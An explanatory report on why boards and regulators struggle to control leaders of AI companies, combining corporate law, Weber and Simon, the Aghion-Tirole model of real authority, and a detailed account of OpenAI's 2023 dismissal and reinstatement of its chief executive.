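# Formal authority and practical power: why boards and regulators struggle to control the leaders of AI companies

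## Formal authority, practical power and the argument in outline

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later Altman was back in the job and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were on their way out, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

The episode is a recent case of an old problem in law, economics and sociology, which is that a person or body can have the right to decide and still be unable to make the decision hold. Formal authority is the legal right to make or reverse a decision, and it comes from a law, a charter or a contract. Practical power is the ability to determine what happens, whoever holds that right. Lawyers use the terms *de jure* and *de facto* for much the same contrast, and commentators writing about OpenAI in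 LegalTech News admitted that they often have to remind themselves not to confuse legal control with actual power.

Formal authority and practical power usually belong to the same people, but not always. For example, a restaurant's owner may live in another town. The owner can dismiss the head chef with one phone call, but the chef hired the cooks, deals with the suppliers, knows which bills are overdue and greets the regulars by name. If the owner fires the chef, the cooks may walk out too, and within days the owner may have to negotiate the chef's return. The owner has formal authority throughout, but the chef has a good deal of practical power. That power comes from affordances, the actions open to a person because of their position. In a large company, affordances include access to people and systems, contacts, control of staff and money, and public attention.

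An observer can assess practical power before a conflict begins by listing affordances, such as who hired the senior staff, who talks to the investors, and who could run the company at short notice if the chief executive left. This avoids the circularity of inferring power from the outcome. If Altman's return proves that he had practical power, and his staying out would have proved that the board had it, the term explains neither outcome.

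The problem matters for AI because companies and governments now rely on formal rights to restrain AI companies. For example, Stokel-Walker notes that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has explicit authority to halt the release of a model. In this report, an overseer is a board, committee, trust or regulator with formal authority over the company. The leader is the chief executive or founder whom the overseer is supposed to control.

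### What a board does and how it learns

Many American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, and so is OpenAI's nonprofit. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors either manages the company's business or directs the people who do, and in practice it nearly always directs. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, directors' main tasks are to protect the shareholders' investment, choose and remove the officers, delegate operating authority to managers, and supervise the company as a whole. Most directors of large companies have other jobs and meet only a few times a year.

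Unless the company's charter or bylaws set a different rule, a majority of the directors must attend a board meeting for it to make decisions, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, three votes can settle a matter if only five directors attend. Directors can also act without meeting, but only if all of them consent in writing. A chief executive who sits on the board can therefore block a dismissal by written consent, so the other directors have to hold a meeting to vote on it.

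Shareholders who hold a majority of the votes can usually remove directors, with or without a reason, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which shareholders tried to do so, and the Delaware court held that only the board could hire and fire officers. Shareholders who want a new chief executive must therefore persuade the directors or replace them. A chief executive who controls most of the votes can often use that same power to replace the directors, who would otherwise be able to dismiss the chief executive.

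Between board meetings, the chief executive runs the company, which includes hiring and promoting senior staff, setting budgets, negotiating with investors and large customers, and deciding what goes into the papers that directors read before they vote. Few boards have their own staff to check those papers. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a director who never checks the papers may be safe in court, provided there was no reason to distrust them.

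Directors owe the company two main duties, according to the lawyers in LegalTech News. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. The duty of care can be hard to meet because the person who knows the material facts is often the person whose conduct the board has to judge. OpenAI's directors complained of this problem when they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

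### A nonprofit or a trust above a business

In an ordinary company, shareholders are at the top of the chain of authority, and they want a return. Some AI developers have put a body with a different purpose there. In 2023 a nonprofit corporation was the ultimate parent of OpenAI's business. The business could take outside investment, but contracts capped what investors and employees could earn from it, and investors had no representative on the nonprofit's board. Delaware courts judge nonprofit directors' duties by standards developed for ordinary companies, so it is hard to say whose interests count. OpenAI's charter declares a primary duty to humanity, but the lawyers in LegalTech News doubted that the law would let directors serve humanity to the exclusion of investors and employees.

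OpenAI's business has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Stokel-Walker reports that the change took place in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. Anthropic, a rival developer and also a public benefit corporation, uses a mission trust, a body with no financial stake that appoints directors to protect the company's purpose. The trust has places for five trustees and can choose four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three.

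A board of this kind has strong rights but very few people who support it. Holden Karnofsky, who has served on several nonprofit boards, wrote in *Nonprofit boards are weird*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that such boards combine great power with unclear responsibility and almost no accountability. The usual worry is that such a board will abuse its position. But because its directors answer to nobody in particular, they may also find that they have no allies in a dispute.

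### Why people obey, and when they stop

Formal authority failed to guarantee practical control long before the technology industry existed. The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968), described officials who control an apparatus they do not own. The state or the firm owns the buildings, the files and the money, but the officials know the work, and their political master is "a dilettante facing the expert". Weber thought this held whether the master was a king, a parliament or a whole electorate with the right to remove officials. His example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose officials ignored his angry decrees to abolish serfdom as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials also increase their advantage through secrecy, and Weber thought they naturally prefer a parliament that is poorly informed and hence powerless.

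Yet Weber did not think that being indispensable guarantees power. Slaves were indispensable to the economies that rested on their labour, and they had no power. A monarch surrounded by people hoping for promotion can easily replace an inconvenient official. The most telling example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who spent years clearing independent statesmen out of the government and making his fellow ministers depend on him. When he resigned, he was surprised that they carried on as if his departure were a routine change of personnel. Weber's explanation was that modern officials owe their loyalty to the office, whereas a vassal owes it to a lord. Both parts of Weber's analysis apply to a chief executive, who is an official in relation to the board and a master in relation to the staff. How easily a board can remove a chief executive depends largely on whether the staff carry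 on working, like Bismarck's ministers, or stay loyal to their leader, like vassals.

The American social scientist Herbert Simon studied authority from the subordinate's side. In *Administrative Behavior*, Simon (1997) points out that the firemen with the hose put out the fire, not their chief. Following the management writer Chester Barnard, he held that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets a superior's decision guide his behaviour without examining its merits for himself. People do this only within what Simon called a "zone of acceptance", and disobey orders that fall outside it. The size of the zone depends on the sanctions behind the order. Simon counted habit, leadership and a shared purpose among these sanctions, and considered them at least as important as the threat of punishment. Dismissal is the obvious punishment for an employer to threaten, but it does not frighten people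 who could quickly find an equally good job.

Under Simon's definition, authority can run upwards. An executive who accepts a secretary's recommendation about filing cabinets without re-examining the reasons is accepting the secretary's authority. Likewise, a board that approves the chief executive's plan unexamined is accepting the chief executive's authority, even though the chief executive formally reports to the board. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, later built a model on Weber's observation and called such effective control over a decision "real authority", which is the part of practical power that comes from knowing more.

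### The argument and its limits

These observations combine into an argument about overseers and leaders:

1. Overseers act on information that the leader largely supplies.
2. Their decisions take effect only if other people carry them out.
3. Those people have interests and loyalties of their own.
4. The leader can shape the information, the selection of those people and their loyalties, long before any dispute.
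5. An overseer's legal right may therefore fail when the overseer uses it.

Few people would deny that orders need people to carry them out, or that those people can think for themselves. The argument depends mainly on the leader's ability to shape information and loyalties in advance. That ability varies enormously, and formal authority brings some practical power to counter it. Once a board has validly replaced a chief executive, the bank takes instructions from the new one, the courts recognise the new one's signature, and most employees keep coming to work out of habit. The conclusion is therefore a matter of degree. The more a leader controls the information and loyalties on which a decision depends, the less power the formal right to make that decision gives.

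A Delaware judgment shows that a leader who holds a majority of the votes can still be removed by the board. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Texas software company, in 1984 and owned nearly all of it for over twenty years. In 2007 he sold part of his holding to outside investors but kept a majority of the votes. By 2012 the board had five members: Klaassen, two directors from the investors, and two outsiders he had nominated. On 1 November 2012 the board removed him as chief executive and gave the job to Raymond Hood, one of his own nominees. Laster (2013) held in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* that Klaassen could not challenge the removal.

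Laster's findings of fact explain a good deal of this. Klaassen knew more than the directors, but never for long. Shortly before a quarter ended, he would give them updates that led them to expect good results, and once it closed he had to report that the company had missed its target. In 2009 it took in $37.5 million, half of what it had projected to investors. His choice of directors helped him for a while. In October 2010 the investors' directors were ready to replace him, but Hood talked them into waiting. His staff did not help him. Allegro's first chief operating officer resigned after ten months because he could not work with Klaassen, and other senior executives later resigned for the same reason. When Klaassen finally used his votes, he lawfully removed one director and filled an empty seat, but he and his new appointee were still outnumbered by three directors from the board that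 had dismissed him.

Klaassen had some of the means of resistance and lacked others. A leader can draw on five mechanisms in all:

- Information. The leader influences what the overseer learns and when, so that the overseer sees no reason to act, or cannot judge what would happen afterwards.
- Exit. Staff, investors or partners threaten to leave unless the overseer reverses the decision. The overseer keeps the right to decide but may lose most of what the company was worth.
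- Outside allies. People with no formal part in the decision, such as politicians, customers or the press, make it too costly to maintain.
- Appointments. The leader helps to choose the members of the overseeing body, and disputes are settled in the leader's favour or never arise.
- Rule changes. The leader obtains a new charter, contract or statute that narrows the overseer's right or abolishes it.

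Exit and outside allies tend to produce public fights, with open letters and headlines. A leader who controls the information or the appointments may never need a fight, and an overseer who has seen no reason to object leaves little record for historians. Famous showdowns are therefore a skewed sample, drawn from cases where the leader had neglected the quieter methods or they had failed.

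## How the better-informed party ends up deciding

Aghion and Tirole's model shows how an overseer can end up approving whatever the leader wants. In the model, a principal with formal authority hires an agent to find a project and carry it out. Aghion and Tirole had boards and company management in mind, among other pairs, so the board can stand for the principal and the chief executive for the agent.

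### The model step by step

At the start, several possible projects, such as products a company could develop, look exactly alike to both parties. Each would bring the board a certain profit and the chief executive a certain private benefit, such as prestige, useful experience or less work. The board's favourite project is worth B to the board, and the chief executive's favourite is worth b to the chief executive. Doing nothing is worth zero to both. Some projects are bad enough that picking one at random is worse than doing nothing.

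Two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β, measure how closely the parties' aims agree. If the chief executive's favourite project goes ahead, the board gets αB on average. If the board's favourite goes ahead, the chief executive gets βb on average. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and α and β both equal the probability that the parties prefer the same one, which is called their congruence. When α is 0.5, the chief executive's favourite is also the board's favourite half the time and worth nothing to the board the rest of the time.

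Both parties then investigate, and each learns either the value of every project or nothing. The board learns the values with probability E and the chief executive with probability e. Each chooses how hard to try. The burden of effort is g_P(E) for the board and g_A(e) for the chief executive, and both rise more and more steeply with effort. For a part-time director, the burden is mainly time. In the basic version, the chief executive's pay is fixed, so only the private benefit and the effort matter to them.

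There are three possible outcomes:

- The board is informed, which happens with probability E. It picks its own favourite, whatever the chief executive recommends.
- The board is uninformed but the chief executive is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. The chief executive recommends his or her own favourite and the board approves it.
- Neither is informed, and nothing happens.

Adding up these outcomes and subtracting the costs gives the expected payoffs of the board (u_P) and the chief executive (u_A):

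u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

A board that does not understand the chief executive's proposal can only approve it, reject it or substitute another project at random. Approving it brings the board αB on average, which is more than zero. Rejecting it brings nothing, and a random substitute risks a disaster. The board therefore does best to approve, even if it suspects the chief executive of pursuing private benefits. It keeps the right to overrule the chief executive but has no good reason to use it, so the chief executive has real authority without any formal authority.

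This result assumes that the chief executive's favourite project never harms the board. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would lose the board money. If the chief executive has evidence that directors can check, which economists call hard information, the board can refuse to approve any proposal until it sees proof that it is not the harmful one. An uninformed board therefore keeps some power if it can demand such evidence and is willing to say no without it. If it has only the chief executive's word, which is soft information, it has to guess.

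Each party chooses the level of effort at which a little more knowledge is worth exactly what it costs. In symbols, where g′ is the cost of a little more effort:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

An informed board gets B, whereas an uninformed one can expect only αeB, so becoming informed is worth the difference. That difference is smaller when the chief executive is well informed (high e) and shares the board's aims (high α), which gives the board less reason to investigate. The chief executive's knowledge affects the decision only when the board is uninformed, so a chief executive who expects the board to overrule most proposals will put little work into them.

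The model applies to decisions where nobody knows the right answer at the start, such as which product to build. Close supervision of these decisions can discourage the person best placed to find the answer. Closer checks for fraud simply make people behave better, because everyone knows in advance that embezzlement is wrong.

### When losing control is cheap

A numerical example shows how much losing control hurts the board. Let B and b both be 1, let the chief executive's cost of effort be e²/2, and let the board's be cE²/2, where a higher c means the board finds it harder to learn about the business. Solving the two conditions gives E = (1 − α)/(c − α) and e = 1 − E. The table compares boards with c = 2 and c = 4, assuming that β = α.

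| Congruence (α) | Board's cost (c) | Board decides | Chief executive decides | Nothing happens | Board's payoff | Chief executive's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 44% | 22% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 14% | 73% | 12% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 47% | 28% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 23% | 59% | 18% | 0.18 | 0.32 |

With congruence at 0.5, doubling c raises the share of cases that the chief executive decides from 44% to 73%, yet the board is slightly better off. It gets its favourite project less often, but the chief executive works harder and finds a project more often, and half of those projects suit the board. The board also puts much less effort into supervision, which more than makes up for the slightly worse projects.

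When congruence is 0.1, the chief executive's share rises from 28% to 59% and the board's payoff falls from 0.28 to 0.18. The chief executive again works harder, but nine times out of ten the resulting project is worthless to the board. The break-even congruence in this example is about 0.4.

Losing control therefore does more harm the more the two parties' aims differ. A shareholder-elected board and a chief executive with a large shareholding both want the company to be worth more, so they can disagree about a good deal without much harm. A board with a duty to protect a public mission may have more to lose. If the mission sometimes calls for delaying a profitable product, the board's aims differ most from the chief executive's in exactly the decisions for which the founders created the board.

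### Busy boards, urgent decisions and several masters

In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload is another factor that shifts real authority towards subordinates. A superior who supervises many people has less attention for each of them, so each gets their way more often. Aghion and Tirole find that a well-designed organisation is always somewhat overloaded, because subordinates take more initiative when they know that the boss is too busy to interfere. A boss who merely promised not to interfere would not have the same effect, since nobody would believe the promise. A board can also be overloaded by accident, as directors with full-time jobs elsewhere may have little attention to give even to one company.

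Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the board starts investigating only when a proposal arrives, and the company loses income while it waits. The sooner a rival will make the product obsolete, the less time the board should spend checking. Suppose also that the board has a 10% chance each week of fully understanding the proposal. Ignoring interest, Aghion and Tirole's formula implies that with congruence at 0.5, the board should approve without any checks if the product will be obsolete within ten weeks. With congruence at 0.9, the limit is ninety weeks. A chief executive with a self-serving project might therefore be tempted to submit it late, although a late proposal can itself make directors suspicious. Directors can protect themselves by starting early. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

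The number of superiors matters too. If several partners share the profits equally, each does all the work of their own investigating but gets only part of the benefit, so each is tempted to leave it to the others. Together they may then know less than a single owner would. But they may know more than a single owner if each can learn a little with almost no effort but cannot learn much more, because their findings add up. When the superiors also have different aims, a subordinate may be able to play them off against each other. A divided board can still be strong, though, because disagreement can also make each member check more carefully and veto more often.

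Performance pay also increases a chief executive's real authority. A chief executive who earns more when profits are high works harder to find a good project, so the board checks less. If the reward is large enough, the chief executive gives up the private benefit and always recommends the project the board prefers. The chief executive then decides more often, but the board has little reason to mind. This solution requires a result that the board can measure and reward, such as profit, so it may not work for a nonprofit's mission.

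### Why a chief executive may keep quiet

So far the board has had to find everything out for itself, but the chief executive may already know something that would help, such as which few projects deserve a closer look. Telling the board makes it more likely to become informed and choose its own favourite, which is worth βb to the chief executive on average. If the board stays ignorant, the chief executive can expect eb, where b is the value of his or her own favourite and e is the chance of finding it. A chief executive with no formal authority therefore withholds the information whenever β is below e.

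A hard-working chief executive thus gains more from the board's ignorance than a lazy one, and has more reason to keep quiet. In the table, e is higher than β in all four cases. If the chief executive could halve the board's cost, from 4 to 2, by explaining the business properly, the effect would depend on congruence. With congruence at 0.5, the chief executive's payoff would fall from 0.44 to 0.39 and the board's would also fall slightly, so both are better off if the chief executive keeps quiet. The chief executive has most to lose by sharing information when it is most valuable to the board. With congruence at 0.1, the chief executive's payoff would fall from 0.32 to 0.19, while the board's would rise from 0.18 to 0.28.

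This can happen without the chief executive lying, because the board may never hear which question it should have asked. The chief executive has a reason to stay silent when the board could use the information to overrule them. That reason would disappear if the board handed over the formal right to decide. In the basic model, an agent with that right always gains when the principal knows more. A board can therefore make a chief executive more candid by giving up its power, but a board whose main purpose is to say no would lose more than it gained.

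Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, found a similar problem in the two jobs that directors do. Directors advise the chief executive and also monitor him or her, which in this model means trying to impose a project of their own. They do both jobs better if the chief executive tells them about the company. Sharing information therefore brings better advice but also more interference, because informed directors have more to gain from stepping in. It raises the probability of interference by Iσ², where I is the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ² is the uncertainty that the chief executive still faces after hearing the board's advice. The benefit of good advice doesn't depend on the board's independence, but the expected loss of control grows with it. A chief executive who cares enough about staying in control will therefore stop sharing information once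 the board's independence exceeds a certain level.

Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that interferes less and hears more. But if the chief executive is extremely attached to control, only a very tame board would hear anything. Shareholders may then prefer a fully independent board, even though the chief executive will tell it nothing, as long as the directors have a fair chance of learning the facts in other ways. Another solution is to separate advising from supervising, as some European countries do by having one board for management and another for supervision. In the model, the chief executive can then talk openly to the advisers without encouraging the supervisors to interfere.

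*A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) asks whether executives or outside directors should control the board. Executives know part of what a good decision requires, and outside directors can learn the rest only with effort. Executives also want the company to be larger than is best for profits. If the two groups shared no information, a board controlled by executives would decide without the outsiders' knowledge and with a bias towards growth, while a board controlled by outsiders would avoid that bias but lack the executives' knowledge. Executive control can therefore be better for shareholders when the executives know a great deal and their bias is small. Adding outsiders does not necessarily help, because each then has less reason to study the business.

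These theories give reason to doubt the reforms that followed the collapse of Enron and other scandals of the early 2000s, when Congress and the American stock exchanges required companies to have more independent directors. However, their central claim is hard to test because, as Adams and Ferreira concede, it would be difficult to measure how much managers tell their boards. Some evidence also suggests that uninformed directors can be useful. Harris and Raviv describe experiments by Gillette and colleagues (2003) in which insiders wanted to accept every project, while uninformed outsiders could veto any of them. The average project lost money, so outsiders who learned nothing had good reason to refuse. In the great majority of cases, only the profitable projects went ahead. An uninformed veto can therefore work when refusal is the sensible default. It is much weaker when most proposals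 are good and delay is harmful, and executives of a fast-growing company will usually insist that this is their situation.

A board can also look for information elsewhere in the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) argues that part-time directors who depend on management's reports need an independent ally inside the company, such as an internal audit team. In the model, an ally makes it easier for the board to find things out and gives the chief executive less control over what the board learns.

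### An informed board can still lose

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed board always gets its way. The model can explain why directors leave a chief executive alone for years, but not why they might dismiss one and then have to reverse the dismissal, because nobody in the model has a reason to quit. Even when the board overrules the chief executive, its choice gives the chief executive some benefit, so Aghion and Tirole saw no need to include the option of quitting. They add that the right to quit would matter if the board's favourite project could seriously hurt the chief executive.

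They also sketch an extension in which the board can stop a project after it has started, but only at a cost, so it steps in only if the project is bad enough to justify that cost. Their examples include impeaching a president and replacing managers through a takeover. Overruling a chief executive can be similarly drastic. Joseph Bower wrote, in an article that Adams and Ferreira quote, that doing so by a formal vote is "tantamount to firing the CEO". A board may therefore put up with many decisions it dislikes rather than take that step.

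But in the extension, the board knows how damaging a reversal would be before it acts, and the chief executive cannot change that. At OpenAI, the damage depended on what employees and investors did after the board announced its decision. The information model is therefore more useful for the period before Altman's dismissal than for the five days after it.

### What OpenAI's directors said they knew

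Much of the public evidence about that earlier period comes from a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, had sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. Two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified by recorded video.

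Toner testified that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that she had seen screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being "very informed about things". She concluded from this that Altman had little interest in helping the directors supervise the company.

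Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with directors, as Robertson and colleagues reported. Zilis sat on the board from 2020 to 2023 and is the mother of four of Musk's children, so the jury had reason to treat this evidence with care. Still, Toner and Zilis agree that the board was not told about ChatGPT before its release. The board still had the right to stop a release, but the directors had no chance to consider using that right before the public had the product.

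According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about its nonprofit structure, but that structure depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. McCauley said the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and also spoke of lies, resistance to oversight, repeated crises and complaints from senior leaders.

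Distrust is a worse problem for a board than too little information. Directors can ask for more information, but if they distrust the answers they have to check them, which takes time and access that part-time directors seldom have. Distrust also weakens the model's argument for approving proposals, which depends on directors believing that the proposals the chief executive prefers will serve the board reasonably often and never do it serious harm. Once directors stop believing this, they may prefer to reject every proposal or find another chief executive.

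Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a claim that was difficult for the board of directors to check. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman falsely said OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. A senior executive could check such a claim by asking the lawyers, but a director would first have to know that someone had made it.

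The board did receive some important information. OpenAI considered a large energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. According to a report carried in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), the board knew of those interests and neither man voted on the deal. Zilis nevertheless thought the deal was "super out of left field", because Helion had not yet shown that its technology worked at scale. Directors who know about a conflict of interest can see that the chief executive's preferences may differ from theirs, but they can't judge from that alone whether the deal is any good.

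The board eventually learned more from people inside the company. Robertson and colleagues report that, according to Toner, the dismissal began with a conversation in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, expressed serious concerns about Altman. Wang reports that Sutskever, who also sat on the board, testified that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception and poor management. Sutskever was the kind of ally that Schuett and colleagues recommend, though he was not independent. With only one such informant, the other directors depend heavily on his judgement and on his willingness to stand by it.

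Altman denied in court that he had been dishonest. Wang reports that he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings". He also called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and criticised how the board had handled his removal. When Musk's lawyer pointed out that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied, misled or deceived them, Altman said he disagreed, according to The Mendocino Voice.

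These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Altman's denial concerns his intentions, and a board can be badly informed even if nobody means to deceive it. Perhaps managers did not expect a product to matter much, or each assumed that someone else had told the directors. The testimony about ChatGPT is good evidence that the board was poorly informed, but weaker evidence that Altman wanted it to be. Murati's allegation is harder to explain as an oversight, because it concerns a specific statement that was either true or false.

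Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about how nonprofits should work. Schizer said that if Musk's version of the facts was correct, Altman's failure to give the board complete and reliable information was unacceptable. His opinion was about what a board should expect from a chief executive, and others had to establish what Altman had told the directors. The Mendocino Voice reports that Schizer charged $1,500 an hour for this work.

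After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had found a breakdown in trust between the previous board and Altman. This finding agrees with McCauley's account of how the relationship ended, but does not establish who was to blame. According to Robertson and colleagues, Zilis later complained that the investigators had not told the public what really happened.

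The trial also did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors, because the case ended on a missed deadline. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed Musk's claims.

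## Why OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive but not keep him out

The four directors who had come to distrust Altman were Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner said in a podcast interview covered by Fortune (2024) that Altman had "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" whenever they raised a concern. Altman and Brockman, the board's chairman, held the other two seats. If all six directors attended a meeting, four votes were exactly enough to dismiss the chief executive.

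### From Friday noon to Tuesday night

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) reprints in full the timeline Brockman soon published of what followed. When Altman joined the video call on Friday, every director except Brockman was there. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. Sutskever texted Brockman at 12:19 p.m. and sent him a link to a second call four minutes later. Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but could stay on as president because he was "vital to the company". According to The Verge's *The blip*, he testified in 2026 that this call lasted eight minutes and that nobody gave him a reason.

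OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal at about the same time, naming Murati as interim chief executive, predicting "a seamless transition" and promising a formal search for a permanent successor. Murati had known since the night before, but as far as Brockman could tell, the other managers found out only afterwards. Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but a person familiar with the situation told Axios that Microsoft heard one minute before the public did.

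Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Microsoft's position changed over the weekend. On Friday, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, declared his commitment to "Mira and the team" (Microsoft, 2023). By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready to create a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, according to court filings described in Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*.

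Meanwhile, Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters, trying to negotiate his return. On Sunday night the directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new research team.

On Monday, OpenAI staff published a letter to the board. They said that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, and that they would leave "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 500 employees had signed by 9:36 a.m. Eastern time (Windows Central, 2023), and more than 700 by 2:33 p.m. (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees, or 97%, had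 signed. Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal three days earlier, also signed and publicly expressed regret.

After Sutskever changed his mind, the board's other three remaining directors could still outvote him, because Altman and Brockman were gone. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that the three were ready to test whether the employees would really quit. By then OpenAI's customers were enquiring at rival companies, and its venture investors were looking for grounds to sue. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to step down. Sutskever later testified about unsuccessful talks on a merger with Anthropic. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about the idea. DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that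 even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return, with a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined, and D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

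The old board did not give in completely. The staff had demanded that every director resign, but one stayed. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his seat back, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened. OpenAI confirmed in messages to staff on 29 November that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. But the new directors gave Altman a seat again when the review ended in March 2024, less than four months after he had lost his.

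### Why each departure makes the next one easier

Neither the staff nor Microsoft had the right to overrule the directors. They had an exit threat, which was powerful because the value of a job at OpenAI depended on who else stayed. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that staying is worth s(1 − x) to each employee, where s is the value of working at OpenAI with all its staff and x is the share of colleagues who leave. Leaving is worth r, the value of the best job elsewhere. An employee does better by leaving if r is greater than s(1 − x), which is the same as saying

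x > 1 − r/s

Economists call this a coordination game, because each person's best choice depends on what the others choose.

Let s be 10. If the best outside offer is worth 3, an employee should leave only once more than 70% of colleagues have gone, which at OpenAI would have been 539 people. If the offer is worth 9, the tipping point is 10%, or 77 people. With either offer, an employee does best to stay if everyone else stays and to leave if everyone else leaves, but the better offer makes a mass departure much easier to start. If Brockman and eighty devoted colleagues had walked out, the other employees would have stayed if their offers were worth 3 and left if they were worth 9.

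Employees usually have to decide whether to leave before they know what their colleagues will do. If an employee thinks every share of colleagues leaving, from none to all, is equally likely, the expected value of staying is 5. That employee would turn down an offer worth 3 and accept one worth 9 without waiting for anyone else to move.

A board can also lower the tipping point by making the company less attractive to staff. If the dismissal cut s from 10 to 6, an offer worth 3 would tip the company once 50% of staff had left, instead of 70%.

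### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on who ran the company, but it could raise r. Before the weekend, an employee who wanted to follow Altman would have had to join a start-up that did not yet exist. By Monday, Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, had a place for everyone under the same leaders. It also had a long-term agreement giving it access to what it needed from OpenAI, so the staff could hope to continue much of their work there. The model treats r as fixed, so it probably understates the effect of this offer. Each colleague who joined Microsoft would have made the team there more attractive and OpenAI less so.

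Nadella told a court in 2026 that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. He also feared that OpenAI's employees would leave en masse, which he thought would be bad for both companies. His offer protected Microsoft if OpenAI collapsed, but it also made a collapse more likely by giving the staff somewhere to go.

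Wang reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. This may well be true, because he had little need to demand it. He said publicly on Monday that he would back Altman at OpenAI or Microsoft, so the directors knew that Microsoft could manage without their agreement. But OpenAI needed Microsoft, which supplied its computing power.

Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella about possible candidates, and he objected to two, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions, according to GeekWire. The board was legally free to do so, but it had good reason to listen because OpenAI had just come close to losing its entire staff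 to Microsoft.

### A signature costs less than a resignation

The letter is strong evidence that the staff opposed the board, but weaker evidence that they would have left. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signers as writing only that they "may choose to resign". They would keep their jobs and get their chief executive back if the board gave in, and each of them could still decide whether to leave if it refused.

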